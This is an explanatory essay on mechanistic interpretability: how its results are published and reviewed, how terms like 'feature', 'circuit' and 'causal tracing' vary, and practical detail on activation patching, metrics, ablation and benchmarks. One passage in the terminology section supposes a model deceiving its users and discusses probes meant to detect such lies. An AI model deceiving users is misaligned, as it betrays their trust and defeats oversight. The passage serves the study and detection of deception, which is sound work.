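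Publishing on blogs was only part of the reason NLP researchers and people on the forums were isolated from each other. The paper Belinkov criticised, by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others, was on arXiv, where anyone in NLP could find it, but it still left out the work he had in mind. Many NLP researchers did not know that the forums existed, and people on the forums may have taken their absence for lack of interest. Peer review at an NLP venue would probably have helped, because reviewers there would have known the missing papers.

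### What readers gained

Publishing on blogs was faster than conference review, which usually takes months. On 25 October 2024 Anthropic posted a preliminary note on crosscoders, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that finds features shared between layers or between models. *Transformer Circuits*, a LessWrong page that collects posts on the subject, lists an open-source replication dated 27 October. Web pages also allowed interactive figures, which arXiv's PDFs did not, and Anthropic gives this as a reason for publishing the Thread in its present form.

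Forum comments can serve as a public review. Lee Sharkey and two colleagues posted an interim report on using sparse autoencoders to separate superposed features, which they tested first on artificial data. Commenters questioned the assumptions behind that data, and Sharkey replied that the criticism had made him a bit less confident in his method of generating it. The original code was proprietary, so other researchers rebuilt the experiment on artificial data and shared their version. Anyone who finds the report can read the criticism and Sharkey's reply below it, which is rarely possible with a journal article.

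Such attention is uneven, however, and an open thread only works as review if someone qualified takes the time to comment. A LessWrong link to a 2022 Anthropic paper about an architecture change meant to make neurons easier to interpret received a single comment.

Anthropic has sometimes arranged the comments itself. In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* on the Thread. They argue that the company's Claude models have a small set of internal representations that the models can report on and reason with, and they compare this to a theory of human consciousness. Anthropic invited several outside experts to respond, including two neuroscientists who had developed the theory, and released their responses as a separate document.

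The neuroscientists' contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) shows how review changed the paper. In their first draft, the neuroscientists objected that nobody had shown information entering the workspace in an abrupt, all-or-nothing way, as their theory requires. They also thought its estimated capacity of about 25 concepts was high. Anthropic's researchers then added analyses in which later layers quickly settled on one reading of ambiguous evidence, and in which the active concepts formed only about six coherent ideas. The commentary discusses these later findings in italics so readers can see what changed.

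Nanda, who now leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, contributed *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. His team reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. He accepts that such a workspace exists, but not every detail of the properties proposed for it, and he expects Anthropic's tool for reading it to produce many false positives. This tells a reader more than the fact that anonymous reviewers accepted a paper. Still, Anthropic chose the reviewers and which paper they would review, and Nanda had co-written the company's 2021 framework paper.

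Replication has also spread beyond single posts. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, jointly reproduced and extended Anthropic's work on attribution graphs. Their results, too, appeared on a website, Neuronpedia. Checks by people who did not write the original are more persuasive than informal comments.

### Conferences, workshops and surveys

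The newer community began to publish at academic conferences in 2023. Early examples include a study of how GPT-2 identifies which of two people a sentence refers to, and one of how a small network learns modular addition. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability in 2024, and NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, hosted one in 2025. Nanda helped organise the ICML workshop, as did Geiger, whose 2020 work the popular guide had left out.

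Workshops bring people together and make their papers easy to find, but they don't settle whether those papers count as peer-reviewed. Barez and colleagues still print workshop papers in green, as they do blog posts. The ICML and NeurIPS workshops also did little to bring authors to NLP venues. Belinkov publicly invited submissions, and BlackboxNLP held a panel in 2023 on the divide between the two communities, yet Saphra and Wiegreffe found a year later that mechanistic interpretability researchers still mostly stayed away. ACL's restrictions on preprints, since dropped, had discouraged them. By July 2026 the divide had weakened enough for ACL's *Findings* series to publish a survey of mechanistic interpretability.

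Surveys have probably done more to reconnect the literature. Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves published a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety in the peer-reviewed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) organises the field around causal mediation analysis, which Vig's group had used four years earlier. Rai and colleagues arrange their survey by research task and keep a list of papers on GitHub, which helps readers find the papers that address their question.

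Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, go back much further. They connect sparse autoencoders to research on sparse coding from 1996, and the search for circuits to work in the early 1990s that extracted simple step-by-step machines from recurrent networks. Their survey covers methods up to mid-2026, but it has almost 130 pages before the references, so it works better as an overview to consult than as a first reading. Summarising an unreviewed result in a survey also doesn't substitute for reviewing it.

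### Where new results appear

Anthropic still releases its main interpretability results on its own site. RSS Parrot's copy of the feed dates both papers that introduced its current circuit-tracing method to 27 March 2025. Papers on how a model counts characters and whether models can introspect followed in October. In 2026 the company published work on emotion concepts in April, a method for translating activations into ordinary language in May, and the global workspace paper in July.

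The feed shows when each piece appeared there, but not whether the authors had also submitted it elsewhere. For circuit tracing, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* provides a second indication, since it gives the Thread as the original paper's place of publication. Goodfire, an interpretability company, likewise put this replication on its own website. Two companies are too few to show how the whole industry publishes.

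## Why do the same words mean different things in different papers?

A newcomer who has found the right papers can still misread them. "Mechanistic" may describe a method or the people who use it, and "feature" may mean something in the text, something in the model or an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Nearly the same experiment can also go by several names.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

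Saphra and Wiegreffe separate two technical meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" from two cultural ones:

- **Narrow technical:** research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, with evidence that certain internal quantities determine others.
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals, including its weights or activations.
- **Narrow cultural:** any research by the community that grew out of Olah's work and the AI safety forums.
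- **Broad cultural:** any research on the interpretability of AI, especially of language models.

Three hypothetical studies examine how a language model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The first trains a linear probe to tell the two kinds apart using the model's activations. The second copies activations from a run on a positive review into a run on a negative one and measures how the model's answer changes. The third rewords the reviews and records only the model's answers.

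| Meaning | Linear probe | Activation patching | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | No | Yes | No |
| Broad technical | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow cultural | Depends on the authors | Depends on the authors | Depends on the authors |
| Broad cultural | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it counts as interpretability |

The probe fails the narrow technical test because it finds only a correlation. In the behavioural test, the experimenter changes the input and so examines cause and effect, but never looks inside the model. This test belongs in the last row only if interpretability includes behavioural methods, as it does in Barez and colleagues' overview of the field.

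People do use the term in the third row's sense, odd as it looks. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas remarked in 2024 that the difference between mechanistic and other interpretability seemed to lie mainly in the authors' social network. Technical criteria do not explain every classification. In his 2022 guide, Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic but excluded ROME, the model-editing method that relies on patching.

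### How "mech interp" changed

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his work on circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's output. Most interpretability research on images used such maps at the time. The 2021 framework paper defined the goal as trying to "reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by Transformers". The organisers of the 2024 ICML workshop still spoke of reverse engineering, but added that researchers often do it by examining weights and activations. By then, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many papers used the term for any inspection of a model's internals. Some mechanistic researchers had even adopted gradient-based attribution, the kind of method Olah wanted to distinguish his work from.

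People now often call the field's older goal, complete mechanistic understanding, "ambitious interpretability". Barez and colleagues list it as one of six research orientations, along with "pragmatic interpretability", which concentrates on measurable tasks related to safety. In texts written before about 2023, "mech interp" without an adjective usually means the ambitious kind.

Suppose a forum post from 2021 predicts that mechanistic interpretability will reveal when a model is deceiving its users. Its author probably means that researchers will understand the computation well enough to find which parts compute the true answer and which parts cause the model to give a different one. A reader with the current meaning in mind may instead think of a probe trained on honest and dishonest answers. That reader may conclude that the prediction has come true if the probe does well on a test set,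 or that it was wrong if the probe fails on an unfamiliar kind of lie.

Neither conclusion follows, because an accurate probe shows that something related to honesty can be read from the activations, but not how the model produces a lie, and a failed probe is little evidence of what full reverse engineering would reveal. Someone who learned the word "mechanistic" from the 2021 papers may make the opposite mistake and assume that the builders of a new "mechanistic" deception detector understand the model's reasoning.

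### What counts as a feature?

So far, "feature" has mostly meant a property of the input that a network represents. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses it this way, for a "pattern in the input data" that a layer encodes. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) instead describes features as "directions in the activation space". In research on sparse autoencoders, a feature is usually one entry in the learned dictionary.

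*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists two more uses of "feature". Early work often treated individual neurons as features, and some circuit research uses the word for the nodes of a circuit. The paper itself defines a feature as any subspace of a representation, whether or not it means anything to a person. Machine learning also has an older use of the word, for the numbers that represent a piece of data, whether an engineer chose them or a network learned them.

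Many papers use "feature" for a property, the direction that represents it and the strength with which it is present, so the reader has to work out which one is meant. Suppose a layer's activations have only two entries, and the layer represents the property "this text is in French" with the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the property is present with strength 5, it contributes (3, 4) to the activation. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* calls the property the feature, the direction the feature vector and the strength the feature activation.

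Suppose a sparse autoencoder trained on this layer has one dictionary entry for French legal documents and another for French dialogue, but none for French in general. The model then has "a French feature" if a feature is defined as a direction, but not if it is defined as a dictionary entry.

The same ambiguity affects reported totals. The 34 million features reported for Claude 3 Sonnet were entries in a dictionary whose size the researchers had chosen, and most were never active in their sample. Such an entry is still a feature in the dictionary sense, but there is no evidence that it corresponds to any property of the input.

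Even when two authors mean the same kind of object, they may claim different things about it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) gives the example of a sentiment feature. It might predict a text's sentiment, let researchers steer the sentiment of the model's output, or play a part in the model's own judgement of sentiment. Each claim needs a different test, and passing one doesn't guarantee passing another.

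### What counts as a circuit?

Most authors agree that a circuit is part of a network, made up of components and the connections between them, but they disagree about what that part has to do. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe a circuit as a collection of components "responsible for a particular model behaviour", and say that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest one. *Certified Circuits* (2026) defines circuits as "minimal subnetworks". *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) requires only that the components be "hypothesized to drive the model's behavior on a task".

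These definitions can give different answers for the same model. Suppose either of two attention heads can perform a task by itself. There are then two minimal circuits, one for each head. Someone looking for everything responsible for the behaviour would probably report one circuit containing both heads. Someone who disabled one head at a time would see no change and might report no circuit. Real models contain something similar, called backup heads, which take over when researchers disable the heads that normally do a task. Heimersheim and Nanda admit that this "does not fit well" with their attempts to define a circuit.

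Papers also disagree about whether a circuit must be specific to one task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) argues that it should be, because a set of components that turns up for every task reveals little about any of them. In its experiments on circuits made of larger components, disabling one task's circuit hurt performance on an unrelated task about as much as disabling the unrelated task's own circuit did. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but only a small fraction of the neurons in any one example's circuit recurred across different examples of the same task.

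The meaning of "the circuit for this task" can also depend on the search procedure. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) explains that existing methods usually average scores over all the examples of a task and return one circuit. If the model handles half of the examples one way and half another, such a method cannot report two circuits.

A formal definition doesn't always make a term's meaning clear. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a circuit as a causal graph that reproduces the model's output on a task. The informal explanation beside the definition mentions minimal pathways, but the formal conditions don't require the pathways to be minimal, and a trivial causal model always meets those conditions.

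### Several names for one experiment

Heimersheim and Nanda list interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for activation patching. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) has a similar list in a footnote, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses several of the names as synonyms. In all of these methods, researchers replace an activation and observe the effect. The methods differ in where the replacement comes from and what researchers compare the outcome with.

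| Name | More specific meaning | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Copying an activation from a run on another input | Replacing an activation with anything, including zeros |
| Causal tracing | Adding noise to the input's vectors, then restoring original activations | Any patch from an original run into a corrupted one; following a patch's effects through later layers |
| Interchange intervention | Copying an activation to test whether a proposed algorithm predicts the result | A synonym for activation patching |
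| Causal mediation analysis | Measuring how much of an input change acts through a component | A synonym for activation patching |
| Resample ablation | Copying an activation from a corrupted run into the original one | A synonym for activation patching |

"Causal tracing" is the most confusing of these names. Kevin Meng's group used it for their noise experiment on facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Others extended it to any patch that restores original activations, with or without noise. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) instead uses it for patching one layer and measuring how the activations in later layers change. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend avoiding the name.

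Interchange interventions come from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully summarizes a complicated network. Researchers propose an algorithm and match each of its variables to some part of the network. They then replace a variable's value on one input with its value on another, in both the algorithm and the network, and check whether the outputs agree. The replacement in the network is an activation patch, but the researchers are using it to test a specific prediction, whereas someone who patches every layer in turn may only be looking for a large effect.

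Causal mediation analysis adds a measure of how much of a total effect passes through a given component. Suppose the logit difference between two answers is 4 for one sentence and 1 for an altered version, so the total effect of the alteration is 3. If copying one head's activation from the altered run into the original run lowers the difference from 4 to 2.5, the indirect effect through that head is 1.5, half the total. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) therefore treats patching and mediation analysis as separate levels of analysis, although both replace activations in much the same way.

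Readers comparing papers can confuse total and indirect effects, because the same number can be either one depending on which cause is being considered. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), patching a component measures that component's total effect on a later one, while patching a single connection measures its direct effect. So the 1.5 in the example is both the head's total effect on the output and the input's indirect effect through the head.

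The vocabulary of mediation can also make it easier to see problems that are hidden when the method is just called "patching". *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) points out that the indirect effect includes interactions with other components. Suppose the output changes by 3 only when two heads both change. Patching either head alone then gives 0, so both look unimportant. Suppose instead that changing either head is enough to cause the whole effect. Each head then gets a score of 3, and the scores add up to 6, twice the actual effect. The paper demonstrates both kinds of error in a well-known GPT-2 circuit.

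Papers also disagree about whether ablation counts as patching. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, found that some papers reserve "activation patching" for activations copied from other runs, while others include ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda first contrast patching with ablation, then say that replacing activations with zeros or averages can be seen as a form of patching. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses "patching" for fixing activations at constant values.

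The word "ablation" also refers to more than one operation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that mean ablation, which inserts a component's average activation, is quite different from resample ablation, which inserts activations from other inputs and averages the effects. Suppose a component produces 2 on half of all inputs and −2 on the other half, and the rest of the model squares that number. Mean ablation inserts 0, so the result is 0. Resample ablation inserts 2 or −2, so the result is 4 every time. Two papers could therefore report different results from ablating the same component, and both could be correct.

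### When the same word stands for different quantities

Joshi and colleagues argue from cases like these that "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" can each refer to different estimands (the exact quantities studies are trying to measure) and different kinds of intervention, which makes results hard to compare across papers. If one group measures how accurately a probe detects refusal and another measures how often an edited model refuses, both may report a "refusal feature" even though they measured different quantities.

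They sort such questions with a three-level scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, shown here with their example of a model that refuses harmful requests:

1. **Association:** do certain activations go together with refusal? A probe can answer this.
2. **Intervention:** does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? Patching or steering can answer this for the prompts tested.
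3. **Counterfactual:** on one particular prompt where the model complied, would a different activation have made it refuse? This also requires assumptions about what else would have stayed the same.

Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at the next. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the level of each method with the level the claim's wording suggested. They found that 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than the method allowed. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not seem to explain it.

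That figure needs some care because the annotators were language models that agreed only moderately about how strong the claims were. They scored 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The scheme also put terms such as "encodes" and "the circuit" at the highest level, even where authors may have meant something weaker. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified cases that rested only on conventional wording, the rate fell to 47%. They stress that the result concerns vocabulary and should not be cited as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable.

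The vocabulary is still a problem for newcomers. An experienced researcher may know that "layer 12 encodes sentiment" often means only that a probe can read sentiment from layer 12, but a newcomer has no reason to assume the weaker meaning. The study didn't test how readers interpreted the claims, so it cannot show how often newcomers misread them.

### Glossaries, surveys and stricter definitions

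A glossary is the quickest help. Nanda keeps one on his website, and Heimersheim and Nanda refer readers to it for an introduction to patching. Joshi and colleagues include one in their appendix that lists the competing meanings of "feature" side by side. This is probably more useful for reading old papers than a single preferred definition, because those papers won't be revised to match it. Even with a glossary, readers have to work out which meaning a particular author had in mind.

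Survey writers have tried to organize the terminology, with mixed results. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), the review by Bereska and Gavves, uses "activation patching" as a collective term that includes ablation. The *Primer* uses "intervention" instead of "ablation", on the grounds that researchers replace activations rather than remove them, so its terms are "resample interventions" and "mean interventions". These are more accurate, but they give newcomers more names to learn. Barez and colleagues list probing separately from mechanistic methods in their overview, yet their survey of mechanistic interpretability has a long section on it. They acknowledge that the field's scope is still changing.

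Stricter causal definitions are more precise but harder to use. Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction as a common language for patching, mediation analysis, sparse autoencoders and several other methods. Their definition of a feature doesn't assume that features are neurons or directions, but readers need a good deal of algebra to understand it. Some researchers would reserve "mechanistic" for explanations that trace a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude most of the field's early work. Even the standard account of induction heads wouldn't qualify, because it doesn't explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern.

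A more modest remedy is for authors to define their terms in each paper. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for example, counts a small set of components as a circuit if keeping them preserves much of the model's performance under a stated intervention and evaluation method. Researchers who disagree with that definition can still tell what the experiment tested. Defining terms takes only a few sentences, but it leaves readers to compare definitions across papers themselves.

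Leaving some terms loose can also be reasonable while a field is young. Joshi and colleagues think the various meanings of "feature" reflect real disagreement about the right level for studying a network. Defining features as neurons, for example, would be precise, but it would fit badly with what has long been known, that one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Geiger and colleagues likewise want the choice of units to remain a hypothesis that experiments can test.

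This defence works well for "feature" and fairly well for "circuit". It is much weaker for "causal tracing", since researchers already know how the experiments differ and could give them different names. It hardly applies to "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that NLP researchers adopted that label partly because students and funders were looking for it, so its meaning widened without anyone settling a scientific question.

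## What do experienced researchers know that the papers leave out?

A newcomer can know what activation patching means without being able to do it well. Papers report which prompts and measurements the researchers used, but a newcomer can rarely tell which of these choices mattered. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found little agreement between papers on these details. In their experiments, changing the details changed which parts of a model looked important.

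Most of the know-how comes up in a single experiment. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how it does this. Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and "S-inhibition" heads then make later "name mover" heads attend less to "John". The name mover heads attend to "Mary" instead and copy it towards the output. Researchers often use this task to test their methods because so much of the mechanism is known.

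Patching here means running the model three times: on this "clean" sentence, on a "corrupted" sentence that calls for a different answer, and on the corrupted sentence again with one activation copied from the clean run. If "Mary" becomes more likely again in the third run, that activation probably matters.

### The corrupted prompt

Patching only finds components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If the corrupted sentence has "Mary" in place of the second "John", the right answer becomes "John". A head that only detects that a name should come next behaves the same in both runs, so replacing its output changes nothing. A newcomer might wrongly conclude that the head plays no part in producing the answer.

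Heimersheim and Nanda list several corruptions of a very similar sentence and what each one can reveal. Adapted to this example, they include:

| Names in the sentence | Right answer | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John (clean) | Mary | |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | The indirect object's name and its position |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | The name, but not the position, which stays first |
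| Mary and John … Alice | Unclear | Whether any name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Unclear | Everything that depends on the names |

Experienced researchers recommend small changes to the prompt when exploring, because these narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a suspected circuit, they recommend varying everything the circuit is supposed to handle, replacing all activations outside it with corrupted ones, and checking that the model still behaves as before. The original and changed prompts should also have the same number of tokens. If a two-token name replaces a one-token name, every later token shifts by one position and the saved activations no longer line up.

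Zhang and Nanda's results show how much the choice of prompt matters. They patched every attention head over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they corrupted only the second "John", they found at most one of the three name movers. When they corrupted the two names in the first clause instead, almost every variant of the method found all three.

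They also compared swapping names with adding random noise, the method Kevin Meng's group had used to locate facts. On factual questions, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as swaps did in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, a larger model. This is probably because noise puts the model into states that didn't occur in training. On clean sentences, 58% of the name movers' attention went to the correct name. A swap reversed the names' roles, while noise left attention split 26% to 21% between them. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered all of the lost performance after a swap but only about half after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that earlier results based on noise were wrong. They recommend swaps wherever a suitable replacement exists.

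### The activation to replace

Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching the residual stream first, then moving to finer units such as heads or neurons. The example sentence has 14 tokens, counting the comma, and GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. So patching the residual stream at every layer and position takes 168 runs, while patching every head at every position takes 2,016.

If the only change is to the second "John", most of those runs are unnecessary. Heads only move information forwards, so the nine positions before that name have identical activations in both runs, and patching them cannot change anything. That leaves five positions and 60 runs. An effect at one of the earlier positions would mean a bug in the code.

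Large effects in late layers are easy to over-interpret because a late activation saved from the clean run already contains the results of the earlier layers' computation. For example, restoring the residual stream at the last position after the last layer always gives the clean answer, so it can't show where the model computed that answer. Similarly, restoring a name mover's clean output can help bring back "Mary" even while the S-inhibition heads it normally depends on are still corrupted.

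Researchers find out how two components are connected by using path patching, which lets a replaced activation reach only one later component. Suppose head A affects the output and head B reads from A. Unlike ordinary patching, path patching can show whether A works entirely through B or acts directly, with B only strengthening or weakening the signal.

Some researchers patch several neighbouring layers at once. Zhang and Nanda found that patching windows of three, five and ten layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. Each peak measures the effect of patching the whole window, so crediting it to the middle layer would be a mistake.

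### The direction of patching

The procedure above, called denoising, copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether they are enough to restore the behaviour. Researchers can also copy corrupted activations into the clean run, called noising, to test whether the behaviour depends on the activations they replace. The two tests can give opposite results for the same activation.

Suppose two components, A and B, feed into the answer. In one model the answer needs both of them, and in another either is enough.

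| Patch | Both are needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A or B alone in the corrupted run | Nothing happens | The behaviour returns |
| Damage A or B alone in the clean run | The behaviour breaks | Nothing happens |

If a behavior needs both components A and B, restoring only A doesn't recover it because B is still corrupted. If either component is enough, damaging only A doesn't remove the behavior because B still works. Someone who patches in only one direction could therefore miss both components in one of these cases. Testing every pair would help, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads.

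Real transformers contain both arrangements. A later head that needs an earlier head's output resembles the case where both components are needed, and backup heads resemble the case where either is enough. Even careful explanations can go wrong here. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, says that if restoring an activation leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was "encoded elsewhere". That inference is unsafe when both components are needed, because the restored activation may hold half of the information. In their account of the case where either component is enough, Heimersheim and Nanda twice write "denoising" where the argument requires "noising", which could easily confuse a reader new to the terms.

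The advice on direction is based mainly on invented circuits like these and the two researchers' experience. Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising and left the comparison with noising for later work.

### The metric

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Researchers often convert it into a recovery score:

```
score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)
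```

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0 after patching. The score is (0 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.5, so the patch recovered half of the gap between the two runs. A score of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery, although scores can fall outside that range.

Probability is easier to understand than logit difference, but it can mislead. Suppose three components each add 2 to the logit difference, taking it from −3 to 3. If "Mary" and "John" are the only possible answers, the probability of "Mary" rises from about 5% to 27%, then to 73%, then to 95%. The second component seems to matter twice as much as the others only because it came second. Restoring each component separately in the corrupted run adds 22 percentage points, for a sum of 66, while restoring all three together adds 91. Measured by logit difference, each component accounts for one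 third of the change, regardless of order.

The logit difference suits transformers because the logits are roughly a sum of the components' contributions. It also stays the same when a component raises the logits for "Mary" and "John" equally, whereas the probability of "Mary" could rise because names in general have become more likely.

Measuring probability can also hide components that make the model worse. GPT-2 small has two "negative name mover" heads that reduce the model's preference for the correct name. After the swap, the average probability of the original answer was 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than three points. Patching one of the heads lowered it by 2.2 points, which fell short of Zhang and Nanda's threshold. With three unrelated names, the probability was 0.05%, and neither head was detected. Measuring the logit difference, which has no such lower limit, revealed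 both heads.

The logit difference also has a weakness. A patch that broke the model and left it unable to tell the names apart would bring the difference to 0, which gives the same 0.5 score as above. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest checking the two answers separately. If the patch made "John" less likely but "Mary" hardly more likely, it may only have damaged the model. They trust the logit difference most, but advise computing several metrics, since this takes little extra compute once the model has run.

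Accuracy is a poor metric for exploratory patching. A patch that moves the logit difference from −3 to −0.5 doesn't change the model's answer, so it scores zero, and the next small contribution that pushes the difference above zero gets all the credit. Accuracy is more useful at the end, for checking whether a proposed circuit can do the task.

### Removing a component

Ablation needs no second prompt. The simplest version replaces an activation with zeros, but zero has no special meaning inside a network. Suppose a component outputs 12 when a name is repeated and 10 when it isn't, and later layers have adapted to values in that range. Setting the output to 0 removes the information about repetition, but also gives the later layers a value they never normally receive. Setting it to the mean, 11, removes the same information and disrupts the later layers less. The mean can still be a value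 that never occurs. Swapping in activations from another sentence avoids this problem because the model produces those activations itself.

Ablation is also less specific than patching from a corrupted prompt. Removing a component has an effect if the component does anything useful for the sentence, including detecting that the text is English. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer this kind of patching in most situations.

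After an ablation, other components may compensate for the damage. If an ablated head normally adds 2 to the logit difference and backup heads make up 70% of the loss, the measured effect is only 0.6. Heimersheim and Nanda take the 70% from research on the Hydra effect, and add that the remaining effect is usually large enough to see. Still, compensation makes a small ablation effect weak evidence that a head does little in normal use.

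Negative heads cause the opposite problem. Suppose the helpful heads add 6 and the negative heads subtract 3, for a total of 3. A circuit with half of the helpful contribution and no negative heads also reaches 3, so it appears to explain everything. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as unsolved. One option is to compare the model's whole output distribution with the original. This penalises departures in either direction, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the task.

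### The "interpretability illusion"

Patching a whole component is crude if features correspond to directions in activation space. Subspace patching replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the direction by training it until the patch changes the output as desired. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can produce the desired output for the wrong reason.

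They illustrate this with a small network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output is therefore x, and the first value has no effect on it. An input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1) and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching from the second run into the first along the direction that weights the first two values equally raises their average from 0.5 to 2.5. This adds 2 to each, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had replaced the input. But the patch got its information from the first value, which never affects the output, and changed the output through the second, which is 0 on every unpatched run.

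They then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small, in an MLP layer between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Earlier work had found no significant role for this layer. They trained one direction in that layer and another in the residual stream, each meant to carry the position of the names. The figures are average reductions in the logit difference favouring the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

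| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part is whatever doesn't affect the layer's output, in the case of the MLP layer, or where the name movers attend, in the case of the residual stream. Removing it eliminated most of the MLP effect but barely changed the residual-stream effect. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They found similar directions for facts about landmarks and linked them to ROME, the fact-editing method. A successful edit in one layer therefore doesn't prove that the model stored the fact there.

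Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard these directions as real facts about how a network represents information. They pointed out that the third hidden value in the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal, fails the same test. Patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5, but after they remove the disconnected part, the output is 1.8.

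That counterexample depends on scaling. If the remaining part is rescaled to length one, as the formula for patching a direction requires, the output is 5 again. According to a footnote in the reply, however, rescaling should strengthen the objection. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling. Without rescaling it gives 2.6, which looks better than the genuine direction's result. So the test cannot identify the illusion in the toy network with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues had noted that the distinction is artificial in this network, because a different choice of axes swaps the roles of the directions.

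The objections to the experiments on real models are stronger. The 46.7% reduction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and Wu and colleagues took this as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter even if it doesn't change the answer by itself, because several components usually contribute. In their experiment on facts, they had trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may simply have memorised the desired answer. Their test of name position avoided this problem by using names and sentences that weren't in the training data.

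The two groups agree on where the information is. When Wu and colleagues trained their own directions, patching produced the expected answer about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. The groups disagree about whether a direction counts as an explanation if it can control the output but the model seems not to use it. Whichever side is right, it is sensible to compare a direction's effect with that of the whole component, and to be suspicious if only the direction has an effect.

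The argument was unusually easy for outsiders to follow. Geiger had helped write parts of the first paper, and its three authors commented on a draft of the reply.

### Benchmarks and sanity checks

Even with advice, each researcher still has to make the choices. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixes many of them in a public benchmark covering four tasks, including the one about Mary and John. Every prompt comes with a set of corrupted versions, and a private test set contains names that don't appear in the public data.

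To score a circuit, the benchmark keeps the circuit's connections and replaces activations elsewhere with corrupted ones. The formula resembles the recovery score, but uses the circuit instead of the patched run and a model with all activations replaced instead of the corrupted run. The benchmark applies it at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so researchers cannot raise a method's score by choosing a favorable size.

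Researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals, so Mueller and colleagues split it into two measures. One measures how well a circuit performs the task, and the other how closely it matches the full model. A circuit that scores 1.5 because it leaves out the negative heads does better on the first measure and worse on the second. The second result shows that the circuit doesn't match the full model, though it doesn't identify the missing heads.

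The best methods for finding circuits were attribution methods, which estimate each connection's importance, and methods that learn which connections to keep. DAS was best at locating specific variables, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. Geiger helped create both DAS and the benchmark, so independent submissions to its public leaderboards would be a useful check.

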